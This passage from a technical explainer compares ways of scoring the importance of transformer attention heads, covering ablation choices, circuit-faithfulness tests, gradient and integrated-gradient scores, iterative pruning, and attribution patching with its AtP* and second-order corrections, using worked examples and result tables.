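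Optimal ablation may still leave some spoofing, because some heads always write strong, specific information and may have no neutral constant. The best constant might also push the model to use a mechanism that it doesn't normally use for the task. Li and Janson think this is unlikely, because a model that kept many idle mechanisms would waste capacity. The backup name movers in GPT-2 small are a reason for doubt, since they contribute much more after an ablation on this same task. Optimal ablation also takes more computation, because each head needs its own optimisation instead of one extra pass.

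Li and Janson's scores also can't show whether removing a head helps or hurts the model, because their loss measures distance from the intact model's predictions and is never negative. A head like D in the four-head example, whose removal improves the model, would get a positive score just as a useful head does.

These correlations come from one small model on one task and cover feed-forward layers as well as heads. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to report rank correlations between ablation types over all the heads of a model, so it is unclear how well these results hold for larger models.

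### Results from other models

Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, compared four replacement values in three language models and an image classifier. They replaced individual numbers in the heads' outputs rather than whole heads, and did so before the output matrix mixes the heads. Besides zero, mean and resampled values, they tried the "peak", the value a number takes most often. The peak and the mean differ when a number clusters around two separate values, because the mean then falls between them, at a value the number rarely takes.

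They chose half of these numbers at random, replaced them, and measured the loss.

| Replacement | OPT 1.3B | Mistral 7B | RoBERTa Large | ViT (images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 2.24 | 1.89 | 3.75 | 0.77 |
| Peak | 2.93 | 2.35 | 5.00 | 2.52 |
| Mean | 3.09 | 2.43 | 5.19 | 2.47 |
| Zero | 3.19 | 2.49 | 5.33 | 2.46 |
| Resample (best variant) | 4.26 | 4.52 | 7.85 | 3.22 |

The peak did the least damage in the three language models, but its lead over the mean and zero was small and often within the variation between random selections. Resampling did far more damage than the others, probably partly because Pochinkov and colleagues took the resampled values from random characters, random tokens or machine-generated text, and from random pixels for the image model. Most researchers resample from other inputs of the same task, which are much closer to the original. Even so,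 resampling from random tokens gave the lowest loss in RoBERTa once 90% of the numbers had been replaced, at 11.32 against 12.99 for zeros.

Zero and mean ablation gave similar results here because most of the numbers are spread evenly around zero, so their mean is close to zero. A minority are not spread this way, so the two methods can agree on average and still disagree sharply about a particular head, as with head 1 in the example. Because Pochinkov and colleagues chose numbers at random and did not rank heads, their results don't show how often this happens.

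A forum post describes one such disagreement, in a spare-time experiment on a single layer of Google's open model Gemma-2-2B. The experimenter trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the residual stream into thousands of features, each ideally tied to one recognisable pattern. One feature activated when a word or phrase appeared for the second time. The experimenter ablated the layer's heads one at a time to find which ones drove this feature.

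| Head | Change in the feature under zero ablation | Change under mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |

Zero ablation suggested that head 3 was the source of the feature, and the experimenter drafted a write-up about it before trying mean ablation. Under mean ablation, removing head 3 slightly raised the feature, and the largest change came from removing head 2, which had no effect under zero ablation.

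The post attributes the disagreement to the unfamiliarity of zeros, but there are two other possible explanations. Head 3 might write a nearly constant vector that the feature depends on, like head 1 in the example. Or mean ablation might leave some of the repetition signal in place, because the experimenter averaged the head's output over test prompts that all contained a repetition. Averaging over ordinary text could help separate these explanations.

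The experiment covered one layer, did not include resampling, and measured a feature's activity rather than the model's answers. The two methods also agreed in one case, where removing head 6 reduced the activity of a different feature, which responded to parallel phrasing, by about 30%.

### The same choice in tests of circuits

The replacement value also matters when researchers remove many components at once, as they do when testing a circuit. A circuit is a set of components and connections that researchers believe is responsible for a particular behaviour. They ablate everything outside it and measure the share of the behaviour that remains, which is called the circuit's faithfulness.

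Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated this test on the best-known circuit in GPT-2 small, which performs the name-completion task. The researchers who discovered the circuit had used mean ablation and found that it preserved 87% of the logit difference between the right and wrong names. Miller and colleagues measured consistently lower faithfulness with resampled values. With mean ablation, measured faithfulness rose steadily as they used more prompts to compute the mean. When they also varied other details, such as whether to ablate whole components or single connections, some versions of the test gave more than 100% and others less than 0%.

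When two faithfulness scores differ, we can't tell which is right, because nobody knows the true circuit of a trained model. Miller and colleagues therefore used Tracr, which compiles a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer. One such model computes, at each token, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. Its only working attention head has a direct connection to the input, from which it uses only the position of each token.

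When a connection carries token positions to a head, its value is the same for every input. Replacing that value with one from another input therefore leaves the model working as before, so the connection doesn't belong in the circuit. Replacing it with zeros removes the positions and the model fails, so under zero ablation the connection does belong. Each circuit is correct for the type of ablation used to find it.

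Mixing replacement methods had already caused a misleading result. Earlier researchers had tested three automatic methods for finding circuits, all of which used or approximated resampling, but compared their output with the circuit that zero ablation requires. All three seemed to miss parts of it. When Miller and colleagues applied all three to connections and compared their output with the circuit that resampling requires, every method recovered that circuit perfectly.

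### Whether one ablation is right

Li and Janson argue that optimal ablation is the best method. They define a component's importance by how well the model could have performed without it, and only optimal ablation always gives the best performance without using information about the input. Miller and colleagues conclude instead that "The task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology." In their view, researchers should use zeros if they want to include the mechanism that makes GPT-2 small output a name at all, and the mean if they take that for granted and want to know how the model picks the right name.

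Li and Janson's circuit experiments offer some support for optimal ablation. With circuits of 1,000 connections on the name-completion task, optimal ablation gave a loss 62% lower than with mean ablation and 88% lower than with resampling. Those two results are weak evidence because optimal ablation's constants were trained to lower the loss. The loss was also 32% lower than with counterfactual ablation, which the proof does not guarantee.

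On the name task, the best circuit under optimal ablation had a loss only 29% lower than a circuit of the same size that researchers had worked out by hand. Under the other methods, automatic searches found circuits that were smaller than the hand-made one and had a loss 84% to 85% lower. If the hand-made circuit does contain the right components, optimal ablation is the fairer way to score it.

The main disagreement is over whether the constant part of a head's output counts towards its importance. Optimal ablation can replace a head's output with any constant, so it gives head 1 in the example a score of 0.04, although that head provides most of the output. This score is reasonable if importance means information about the input, but it is a poor measure of where the output comes from.

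Optimal ablation still requires deciding what counts as constant, which is the choice that Miller and colleagues describe. Li and Janson trained a separate constant for most positions in the text when ablating single components, but one constant for all positions when ablating circuits. In the Tracr model, separate constants could reproduce the position information exactly, so the connection would look unnecessary, while one shared constant would erase that information.

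*Thinking Sparks!* uses zeros because it studies what happens when a group of heads is completely switched off, and because mean ablation often barely distinguished one group of heads from another. It interprets a large effect only as evidence that the model needs the heads under complete removal, not as an accurate measure of what they normally do.

For pruning, the right choice depends on what the pruned model will have in the head's place. If the head is deleted and nothing replaces it, zero ablation measures the effect. But a program can also add a fixed vector to the layer's output with almost no extra computation, and Li and Janson note that some pruning methods already train such a constant. If the pruned model will include one, mean or optimal ablation is the better guide. In the two-head example, deleting head 1 raises the loss by 9.04, but deleting it and adding a constant 3 to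 the output raises the loss by 0.04.

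## Gradient scores from the slope of the loss at a head's gate

Removing heads one at a time takes a separate run of the model for each head. A gradient score uses one forward and one backward pass to estimate the effect of removing each head. It measures the slope of the loss as a head's gate moves slightly away from 1, then extrapolates that slope to a gate value of 0.

### Deriving the score

Let L(g) be the loss on one input when one head has gate g and all the other gates stay at 1. Taylor's theorem expresses the loss without the head in terms of the loss of the intact model:

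L(0) = L(1) − L′(1) + R

Here L′(1) is the slope of the loss at gate 1, and R is a remainder equal to half the second derivative of L at some gate value between 0 and 1. Dropping R gives

L(0) − L(1) ≈ −L′(1)

The left side is the cost of zero ablation on this input, so the slope is an estimate of that cost.

The slope doesn't require a physical gate in the model. Since the gate multiplies every number in the head's output h, the chain rule gives

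L′(1) = h · ∇L = Σₖ hₖ × ∂L/∂hₖ

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss at the head's output and the sum runs over every number in that output, at every token. Suppose the output is (2, −1) and the gradient there is (−0.3, 0.1). The slope is 2 × (−0.3) + (−1) × 0.1 = −0.7, so removing the head should raise the loss by about 0.7.

Michel and colleagues take the absolute value of this product on each input and average over the calibration set:

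gate-gradient score = average over x of |h(x) · ∇L(x)|

The score estimates only the effect of zero ablation, so a head that writes nearly the same vector on every input can score highly. Replacing h in the product with the difference between h and another value estimates the effect of ablating the head to that value instead. Attribution patching does this, using the head's output on another input as the replacement.

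The score comes from work on image networks. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, used the same product to decide which feature maps to delete. A feature map is the grid of numbers that one filter produces from an image. They neglected the remainder because it takes a lot of computation, and because their networks used ReLU, a function made of two straight lines, which tends to keep the second derivative small. The second reason is weaker for transformers, since the softmax inside every head is curved.

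The idea of a gate goes back at least to 1988, when Mozer and Smolensky's *Skeletonization* proposed training a network, measuring the relevance of each unit, trimming the least relevant ones and repeating. According to *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues, 2019), Mozer's relevance measure was the average negative slope of the loss at a gate value of 1, which is the gate-gradient score without the absolute value.

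### Where to take the absolute value

The absolute value matters because a trained network is near a minimum of its training loss, where slopes average out to about zero. This includes the slope at a head's gate, because scaling the gate has the same effect as scaling the head's block of the output matrix, which training has already adjusted. *Optimal Brain Damage*, a 1990 pruning method, therefore treated the slope as zero and ranked parameters by the second-order term.

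In 2016 Molchanov and colleagues pointed out that the slopes on individual examples still vary when their average is zero. If they follow a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation σ, their average absolute value is about 0.8σ. The score then measures how much a head's effect varies between inputs, not its leave-one-out effect. For example, a head whose removal raises the loss by 1 on half of the inputs and lowers it by 1 on the other half has a leave-one-out effect of 0, but its gate-gradient score is 1 if the loss is linear in the gate. Michel and colleagues found the absolute value crucial because it stops such inputs from cancelling out.

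Some implementations take the absolute value only after combining the slopes for a batch of inputs, so slopes of opposite sign can cancel and the batch size affects the ranking. *Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* applies the score to a model that generates data by removing noise in steps. For each batch, it picks a noise level, computes one slope per head for the whole batch, and adds the absolute value of that slope to a running total. *Importance Scoring of Transformer Attention Heads in Learning Tabular Data* (2026) also sums over the batch before taking the absolute value. For example, if head P has a slope of 0.2 on every input and head Q has a slope of 1 or −1 at random, taking absolute values per input gives P a score of 0.2 and Q a score of 1. With batches of 64 and averaged slopes, P still scores 0.2, but Q drops to about 0.1. Giving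 each input in the batch its own copy of the gates avoids the problem without extra passes.

When Gong and colleagues compared gradient methods on GPT-2 small, one method averaged the magnitudes of the scores on single examples, while another summed the signed scores over the dataset and took the magnitude of the total. They kept each method's published convention, so the two rankings differ in more than how the gradients were computed.

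The sign of the slope is still useful. *Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination* classifies a head with a negative slope as supportive, since turning it up lowers the loss, and one with a positive slope as potentially harmful. For pruning, the signed score worked better in the four-head example, but in 2016 Molchanov and colleagues got better accuracy in image networks by pruning according to the absolute change in loss.

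In 2019 Molchanov and colleagues squared the slopes instead of taking their absolute values, which gives more weight to heads that matter a lot on a few inputs. A head with a slope of 3 on one input in ten and 0 on the rest has an average absolute slope of 0.3 and an average squared slope of 0.9. A head with a slope of 0.5 on every input has averages of 0.5 and 0.25, so the two methods rank these heads in opposite orders.

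### Other choices that affect the ranking

When Michel and colleagues normalise by layer, they divide each head's score by the ℓ2 norm of the scores in its layer, which is the square root of the sum of their squares.

This normalisation step comes from the 2016 work on image networks, where the scale of some scores changed with a layer's depth. The 2019 paper, which has several of the same authors, argues that the rescaling assumes all layers are equally important and fails in networks with skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. A transformer's residual stream consists of such connections, which is a reason to compare rankings with and without normalisation before trusting its scores across layers.

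The size of the calibration set varies a lot between studies. Molchanov and colleagues averaged over 7,680 images (30 batches of 256) for networks trained on the large ImageNet dataset, and over 10 small batches for networks trained on a simpler dataset. Other researchers have ranked BERT's heads from 200 examples. The type of input also matters. Gabetni, Curci and colleagues (2025), in *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers*, still use this kind of score when they have no data designed for testing uncertainty. They warn that pruning can preserve accuracy on clean inputs while making the model's confidence less reliable, and they generally recommend further training afterwards.

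A researcher can also compute slopes on a head's weights instead of its output. Let w be a weight and s the slope of the loss with respect to it, so that w × s estimates the effect of deleting that weight. Molchanov and colleagues compared two ways of combining these products over all the weights that produce one output:

- adding the products and squaring the total, which gives exactly the squared slope at the gate
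- squaring each product and adding the squares, which prevents cancellation between weights

If two weights have products of 3 and −3, the first method gives 0 and the second gives 18. The first is correct, to first order, for deleting both weights together. But when computed from batch-averaged gradients, it correlated very poorly with the true importance of large groups of weights, because those gradients approach zero by the end of training. They therefore used the second method whenever they worked directly on weights.

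Taking slopes inside the attention calculation is riskier than taking them at the head's gate. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) proves that the slope with respect to a match score, the number that goes into the softmax, can be almost zero even when the resulting attention weight has a large effect. Suppose a head splits its attention evenly between two tokens that carry the same information. Raising one match score moves attention from one token to the other, and the head's output doesn't change. This head would score 0 in a ranking by match-score slopes, however much the model depends on it. The slope at the gate avoids this problem because the gate scales the whole output.

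The main advantage of the gate-gradient score is that it takes little computation. A backward pass usually takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so scoring every head in Llama-3.1-70B takes roughly as much as three forward passes, compared with 5,121 for removing each head in turn. However, the backward pass needs much more memory because the program has to keep the intermediate results of the forward pass. *Resource-Efficient Pruning for Transformer via Low-Rank Importance Estimation* (2026) identifies computing and storing gradients as the main remaining obstacle to using such scores on large models.

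### When the slope is misleading

Consider an input with two possible answers, where one head adds 4 to the right answer's logit and nothing else favours either answer. The loss as a function of the head's gate is

L(g) = log(1 + exp(−4g))

With the head in place, the model gives the right answer a probability of 98.2% and the loss is 0.018. Without it, the probability is 50% and the loss is 0.693, so removing the head raises the loss by 0.675. The slope at g = 1 is −0.072, so the first-order estimate of the increase is 0.072, about one-ninth of the true figure. Adding the second-order term raises the estimate only to 0.213.

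The slope is small because the model is already confident, which is called saturation. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) shows that if a head affects the logits only directly, the part of the gradient that pushes up the right answer is scaled by 1 − p, where p is the probability of the right answer. In this example 1 − p is 0.018, and multiplying it by the head's 4 logits gives 0.072.

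On any single input with two answers, this factor is the same for every head that acts directly on the logits, so it doesn't change their order, but it can when scores are averaged over many inputs. Suppose a second head adds 0.5 to the right answer's logit on other inputs, where the model ends up giving that answer a probability of 50%. Its slope on those inputs is 0.25 in size, and removing it there raises the loss by 0.281. The second head ranks above the first by slope, 0.25 against 0.072, although removing the first raises the loss more than twice as much on the inputs where it acts.

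Measuring the slope of the logit difference avoids this error. In the first example the logit difference is 4g, so the slope predicts a change of 4, which is exactly what removal causes. Other sources of curvature remain, such as later attention layers and feed-forward networks. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026), for example, measured slopes on the attention between particular words, then set that attention to 0.99 and recorded the change in accuracy. The slopes were a good guide to that change overall, but the relationship was not linear, and in some cases it was not monotonic, meaning that a larger change could reverse the effect of a small one.

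Choi, Son and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy Meets Importance*, prove that removing a set of heads increases the loss by at most the sum of their gate-gradient scores plus a term that grows with the squared size of their outputs. They argue that the second term is usually smaller. In the saturation example, it is 4² / 8 = 2, about 28 times as large as the slope. The bound of 2.07 is correct, since the loss actually increases by 0.675, but it is little help in choosing which heads to remove.

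The four-head example shows a different failure. To take slopes, the rule "4 points if A or B is present" needs a version that works for partly open gates. One smooth version, with a, b, c and d as the gates, is

performance = 4(a + b − ab) + 2c − d

At full strength, the slope for A is 4(1 − b) = 0 because B is fully present, and the slope for B is 0 because A is fully present. C has a slope of 2, and D has a slope of −1.

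| Head | Slope | Absolute score | Cost of removing it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| D | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The slopes equal the leave-one-out effects exactly, so curvature does not cause the problem here. The gradient score has the same weakness as single removal, and pruning two heads by its absolute value again deletes A and B.

Redundancy of this kind could have contributed to a result from Choi and colleagues, who pruned BERT by the gate-gradient score and found that accuracy held up for a while and then dropped sharply. Some of the heads deleted during the drop attended strongly to words that reveal a sentence's sentiment, while some of the surviving heads attended mostly to uninformative words. Choi and colleagues attribute this to the score depending only on a head's output and gradient, so they add the entropy of its attention weights.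 But accuracy would also drop suddenly once both heads in a pair like A and B were gone, and recomputing the scores would address that more directly.

### Averaging the slope along a path

Since the loss is steep at some gate values and flat at others, one repair is to measure the slope at several values between 0 and 1 and average. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the average slope over the whole path gives the exact cost of removal:

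L(0) − L(1) = −∫₀¹ L′(g) dg

In practice a program uses a limited number of gate values. The saturation example shows how quickly the estimate improves.

| Gate values where the slope is measured | Estimated cost of removal |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.072 |
| 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 0.454 |
| 0.05, 0.1, …, 1 (20 values) | 0.628 |
| 0.125, 0.375, 0.625, 0.875 | 0.665 |
| Exact cost | 0.675 |

The method is called integrated gradients. Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020) applied it to BERT's attention weights in *Self-Attention Attribution*. For each layer, they multiplied all the attention weights by α and raised α from 0, where no token attends to any other, to 1, where the layer is intact. At 20 values of α, they computed the slope of the right answer's probability with respect to each weight. The attribution of a connection between two tokens is its attention weight times the average of these slopes.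 Some large attention weights had little attribution, including many on the marker that separates two sentences.

A head's importance score is the largest attribution among its connections, averaged over 200 examples. Removing the two highest-scoring heads from each layer made BERT's accuracy collapse, but the model still worked well with only two heads left in each layer. For pruning, the score was competitive with the Taylor method.

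Scoring a head by its largest connection instead of the sum underrates heads whose effect is spread over many connections. A head with 50 connections that contribute 0.02 each has a total effect of 1 but scores 0.02. A head with a single connection that contributes 0.1 scores five times as much.

Scaling a whole layer at once helps with redundancy only within that layer. Suppose A and B from the four-head example are in the same layer. When their gates rise together from 0 to 1, the slope for each head is 4(1 − α), which averages 2, so their scores add up to the 4 points the pair is worth. This resembles a Shapley value, and *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) describes integrated gradients as an extension of Shapley values to continuous quantities. But if A and B are in different layers, B stays at full strength while A's layer changes, so the slope for A is 0 along the whole path. Both heads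 then score 0, as they did without the path. Gong and colleagues also changed one layer at a time, with five steps instead of 20, in the version of this method they used as a baseline.

The path also takes a lot of compute. BERT has 12 layers, so 20 steps per layer means 240 forward and backward passes for each input, compared with 144 forward passes for removing every head. Hao and colleagues report about one second per 128-token text on a graphics card, which is practical for a small model. The result is more detailed than a leave-one-out score because it covers every connection, but the method saves no compute on BERT for someone who needs only one number per head. *Matryoshka attribution* also covers expected gradients, a variant that needs only one backward pass per example because it samples a single point on the path.

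Intermediate points on the path can also be unrealistic. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) tested integrated gradients on large language models by scaling the input vectors up from zero. The attributions concentrated on the first few tokens of the text, and the paper concludes that the method performs poorly when part of the path lies outside the data the model normally processes. Hao and colleagues scaled attention weights instead of inputs, but a layer whose attention weights add up to 0.5 also never occurs in training, which is the same concern as with zero ablation.

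### Recomputing the scores after each removal

Another repair is to measure the slopes again whenever the model changes, because they describe only the current model. In the four-head example, the first round scores A at 0, B at 0, C at 2 and D at 1. If the program deletes A by setting a = 0, the slope for B becomes 4. D now has the lowest score, so the program deletes it next, and performance rises to 6. Deleting the two lowest heads in the original ranking, A and B, would have left performance at 1.

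*Greedy-Gnorm* is an algorithm of this kind, though it uses weight gradients instead of the slope at the gate. A head has a query matrix and a key matrix, which produce its match scores, and a value matrix, which helps determine what it copies. Each round has four steps:

1. Run the calibration inputs through the current model and compute the gradient of the length of the model's output vector with respect to these three matrices, for every remaining head.
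2. Take the ℓ2 norm of each gradient and average it over the inputs.
3. Multiply the three averages together to get the head's score.
4. Delete the head with the lowest score, record the accuracy and start again.

Because the method uses the length of the output, it needs no correct answers to compute its scores, though the paper notes that the loss would work too. When a head puts nearly all its attention on one token, the softmax is almost flat, so the gradients for the query and key matrices are close to zero. The product in the third step would then give the head a very low score, even if the information it copies is essential.

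Guo and Sheridan developed the method and tested it on four models, each with its own task. The numbers of deleted heads below are derived from the parameter counts they report.

| Model and task | Heads deleted | Accuracy | Size (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, financial sentiment | 117 of 144 | 96.82% → 90.08% | 390 → 302 |
| ALBERT, whether one sentence implies another | 3 of 12 | 84.48% → 77.76% | 45 → 42 |
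| RoBERTa, sentiment of tweets | 245 of 384 | 87.80% → 86.40% | 1,356 → 1,110 |
| XLM-RoBERTa, identifying languages | 105 of 144 | 99.73% → 90.97% | 1,061 → 982 |

ALBERT reuses the same 12 heads in all of its layers, so deleting 3 removes a quarter of the heads in every layer. Only RoBERTa came close to its original accuracy, and the others lost between 6.7 and 8.8 percentage points. Model sizes fell much less than head counts, because most parameters are in the feed-forward networks and the vocabulary table.

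Greedy-Gnorm kept more accuracy than a ranking by attention entropy, and generally more than random deletion. Deleting the highest-scoring heads first made accuracy collapse quickly, so the scores contain information about importance. Removing one head also changed the gradients of heads in other layers. But the comparison leaves out the most relevant baseline, the same score computed once and never updated, so it doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from recomputing the scores and how much from using gradients at all. It also leaves out the ordinary gate-gradient score.

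Recomputing the scores after each deletion loses most of the compute that gradients save. Ranking all 144 heads of BERT takes 144 rounds, each with a forward and a backward pass over the calibration set, and Llama-3.1-70B would need 5,120 rounds. Molchanov and colleagues used fewer rounds on image networks by deleting around 2% of the original filters at a time, with further training between rounds and a moving average of the scores from earlier rounds. At that rate, Llama-3.1-70B would need about 50 rounds. But two heads that can replace each other may fall in the same batch. In the four-head example, A and B both start at 0, so a program that deletes two heads per round removes both, even though B's score would rise to 4 once A was gone.

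## Attribution patching and its errors

The gate-gradient score estimates the effect of setting a head's output to zero. Studying one behaviour usually calls for a narrower comparison, between the head's output on a prompt and its output on a similar prompt with a different answer. Activation patching makes this comparison by running the model, and attribution patching estimates the result from a gradient. The estimate takes far less compute when there are many components to score, but its errors tend to be largest for the heads that matter most.

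### Copying an output from another prompt

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, use this pair of prompts:

- x: "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to" (next word: Jessica)
- x′: "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Ashley gave a drink to" (next word: Michael)

Patching one head takes four steps:

1. Run the model on x′ and store the head's output at every token.
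2. Run the model on x and record the metric.
3. Run the model on x again with the stored output in place of the head's own, and let all later layers recompute.
4. Subtract the metric in step 2 from the metric in step 3.

If the metric is the loss, a positive difference means the head was helping on x. Li and Janson call this replacement counterfactual ablation. A head that only tracks grammar writes nearly the same thing on x and x′, so it scores close to zero. A head that responds to the second "Michael" writes something different on x′, and patching it removes a clue that the answer is Jessica.

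Researchers also patch in the opposite direction, copying a head's output on x into a run on x′. Kramár and colleagues describe the direction in the four steps as a test of whether the head is necessary, and the reverse as a test of whether it is sufficient. The two directions can give different results for redundant heads. In the four-head example, suppose performance on x′ is 0 because none of the heads does anything useful. Patching A's output on x′ into the run on x leaves performance at 5, because B is still there. Patching A's output on x into the run on x′ raises performance from 0 to 4.

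### The gradient estimate

Attribution patching replaces steps 3 and 4 with a calculation:

estimated effect = (h(x′) − h(x)) · ∇L(x)

Here h(x) and h(x′) are the head's outputs on the two prompts, and ∇L(x) is the gradient of the metric at the head's output in the run on x. The head from the previous section has output (2, −1) and gradient (−0.3, 0.1). If its output on x′ is (1, 1), the difference h(x′) − h(x) is (−1, 2), so the estimated increase in loss is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5.

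Replacing h(x′) with zeros makes the difference (−2, 1) and the estimate 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7. This estimate is −h(x) · ∇L(x), the negative of the slope at the head's gate, so attribution patching with a zero baseline gives the signed form of the gate-gradient score. Taking the absolute value on each input and then averaging gives the score itself. Kramár and colleagues also take absolute values before averaging over prompt pairs.

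Attribution patching needs two forward passes and one backward pass for each pair of prompts, however many heads there are. That is one more forward pass than the gate-gradient score needs, but patching every head also takes one more pass than removing every head in turn, so for whole heads the two methods save about as many passes. The saving is larger for finer parts of a model. Scoring each head separately at each token of a 1,024-token prompt would take 5.2 million patched runs, and Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and token in the 70-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla.

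They recommend ranking the components by estimated effect size and then patching them one at a time from the top. Patching a component reveals whether its estimate was inflated. But a component with a large effect and a tiny estimate stays near the bottom of the list, so nobody patches it.

### Where a straight line goes wrong

In an early test, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) found large errors. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* compared the estimated and exact effects of connections between components, rather than of heads, in a small model that completes Python documentation. A linear fit had an R² of 0.27, and the estimates were about twice as large as the exact effects. When they moved one connection's value gradually from x to x′, the metric changed quickly and then levelled off, so the initial slope predicted too large a change.

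The estimates were still useful for ranking connections. On two of three tasks, the ranking matched manually identified circuits more closely than an automated search using exact patching did. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that these circuits are an imperfect standard.

They also point out that attribution patching fails completely when the metric is KL divergence from the intact model's predictions, the loss that Li and Janson used. This divergence is zero in the intact model and can't go lower, so its gradient there is zero and every estimate is zero.

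Kramár and colleagues looked for errors that hide important components and traced many of them to saturated attention weights. Suppose a head chooses between two tokens, and the first token's match score is 6 higher than the second's, so the first gets 99.8% of the attention. If patching lowers the first token's score by 8, its attention weight drops to 12%. The softmax is almost flat at the starting point, so the gradient gives an estimated drop of only 2 percentage points instead of 88.

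Cancellation can also hide a component's effect. Suppose a head directly adds 1 to the metric, and a later layer, like the counterweights described earlier, responds by subtracting 0.9. The true effect is 0.1. If the gradient overstates that response by 10%, as 0.99, the estimate is 0.01, a tenth of the true effect.

### The two repairs in AtP\*

AtP\* is the version of attribution patching that Kramár and colleagues developed to find these missed components. For saturation, it recomputes the softmax exactly and uses a gradient only for what comes after it. A head's match scores come from a query vector for the token that is attending and a key vector for each token it could attend to. To estimate the effect of patching the queries, the method takes these steps:

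1. Run the model on x′ and store the head's queries.
2. Run it on x and store the head's keys, its attention weights and the gradient of the metric at those weights.
3. Combine the queries from x′ with the keys from x, and put the resulting match scores through the softmax.
4. Multiply the change in each attention weight by the gradient at that weight, and add up the products.

The procedure for keys is similar, except that it changes one token's key at a time and adds up the effects on every token that attends to it. Repairing all queries and keys in the model this way takes less computation than two forward passes.

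The correction applies only to the softmax that a query or key enters directly. A head's output also changes the queries and keys of later heads, and the estimate of that output's effect still uses a linear approximation of their softmaxes.

For cancellation, AtP\* uses a technique called GradDrop:

1. Pick a layer and set the gradient passing through that layer's contribution to the residual stream to zero.
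2. Compute every component's estimate with the altered gradient.
3. Repeat for each layer in the model.
4. For each component, add up the absolute values of these estimates and divide by the number of layers minus one.

Suppose the head in the cancellation example is in layer 3 of a 12-layer model, and the opposing response comes from layer 8. Dropping layer 8 gives an estimate of 1, because only the direct effect remains. Dropping layer 3 gives 0, and dropping any of the other ten layers gives 0.01. These sum to 1.1, which divided by 11 gives 0.1. This matches the true effect only by coincidence, but it is ten times larger than 0.01, which moves the head up the list, where a researcher may patch it.

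GradDrop needs an extra backward pass for each layer, or about half that if some results are reused. Averaging over many prompt pairs reduces its benefit, because an effect that cancels on one pair often doesn't on another. Kramár and colleagues therefore suggest using both GradDrop and the softmax repair for a single pair. For many pairs, they suggest only the softmax repair for attention components and plain attribution patching for neurons.

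Tests of these methods used Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. For attention components in the largest model, most of the improvement came from the softmax repair. Attribution patching found the components with the largest effects using less compute than other shortcuts, such as patching components in groups. It did only somewhat worse on two unrelated passages of text than on matched prompts. The tests checked whether the important components came early in the list, but not whether the estimated effect sizes were accurate.

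AtP\* can still miss components, so Kramár and colleagues add a check on those that haven't been patched. It patches random subsets of them and, for each component, compares the average effect of the subsets that include it with the average effect of those that don't. A statistical test then gives an upper limit on the largest effect among the unpatched components. The check assumes that effects roughly add up. In the four-head example, A has an effect of 0 when patched alone, but if each head has a 10% chance of being in a subset, the comparison gives 0.4 for A, because one in ten of the subsets that contain A also contains B.

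### The second-order correction

The loss can also curve because of everything that happens after a head's output enters the residual stream. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, argue that this downstream curvature is the main source of error. Writing δ for h(x′) − h(x), they split the true effect into three parts:

effect = δ · ∇L + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

The first part is the attribution-patching estimate. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how the gradient changes as the head's output moves. It reflects the whole network after the head, not just the component itself. When Zhang and Wang corrected estimates for neurons using only the curvature of each neuron's own activation function, the error exceeded 750%, which was larger than with no correction. The network's curvature was 2 to 66 times larger than the neuron's own and almost uncorrelated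 with it.

A program can compute the second part without building H:

1. Compute the gradient at the head's output, and keep the record of how the program computed it.
2. Multiply the gradient by δ and differentiate the result with respect to the head's output, which gives Hδ.
3. Multiply Hδ by δ, halve it and add it to the first estimate.

A single correction assumes that the curvature at the starting point holds all the way to h(x′). If δ is large, the correction may be too large or too small. Zhang and Wang's multi-step version divides the distance into K equal steps and computes a new gradient and correction at each one. The theoretical bound on the remaining error shrinks as 1/K².

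In the saturation example from the previous section, one second-order correction recovered less than a third of the true effect of 0.675, but five steps gave 0.650.

### Results on trained models

Zhang and Wang tested the correction on five families of models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. Their main measure, top-5 error, is the average absolute error of the estimates for the five components with the largest effects under activation patching, divided by the range of the true effects.

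In the name task, x′ has the names swapped. In the year task, the model reads a sentence about a war that began in, say, 1732 and completes it with a later year. In the factual task, it completes a statement of fact. In both of these tasks, x′ has one early token replaced with a random one.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% |
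| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% |
| GPT-2 small, years | 44.06% | 33.80% | 23.33% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.82% | 56.97% | 56.93% |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.65% | 65.58% | 64.41% |

On the name task, five steps removed most of the error in GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. In Pythia-410M, one correction more than doubled the error, while five steps reduced it to slightly below its original level. Zhang and Wang attribute the increase to the difference between the two outputs being too large for the approximation.

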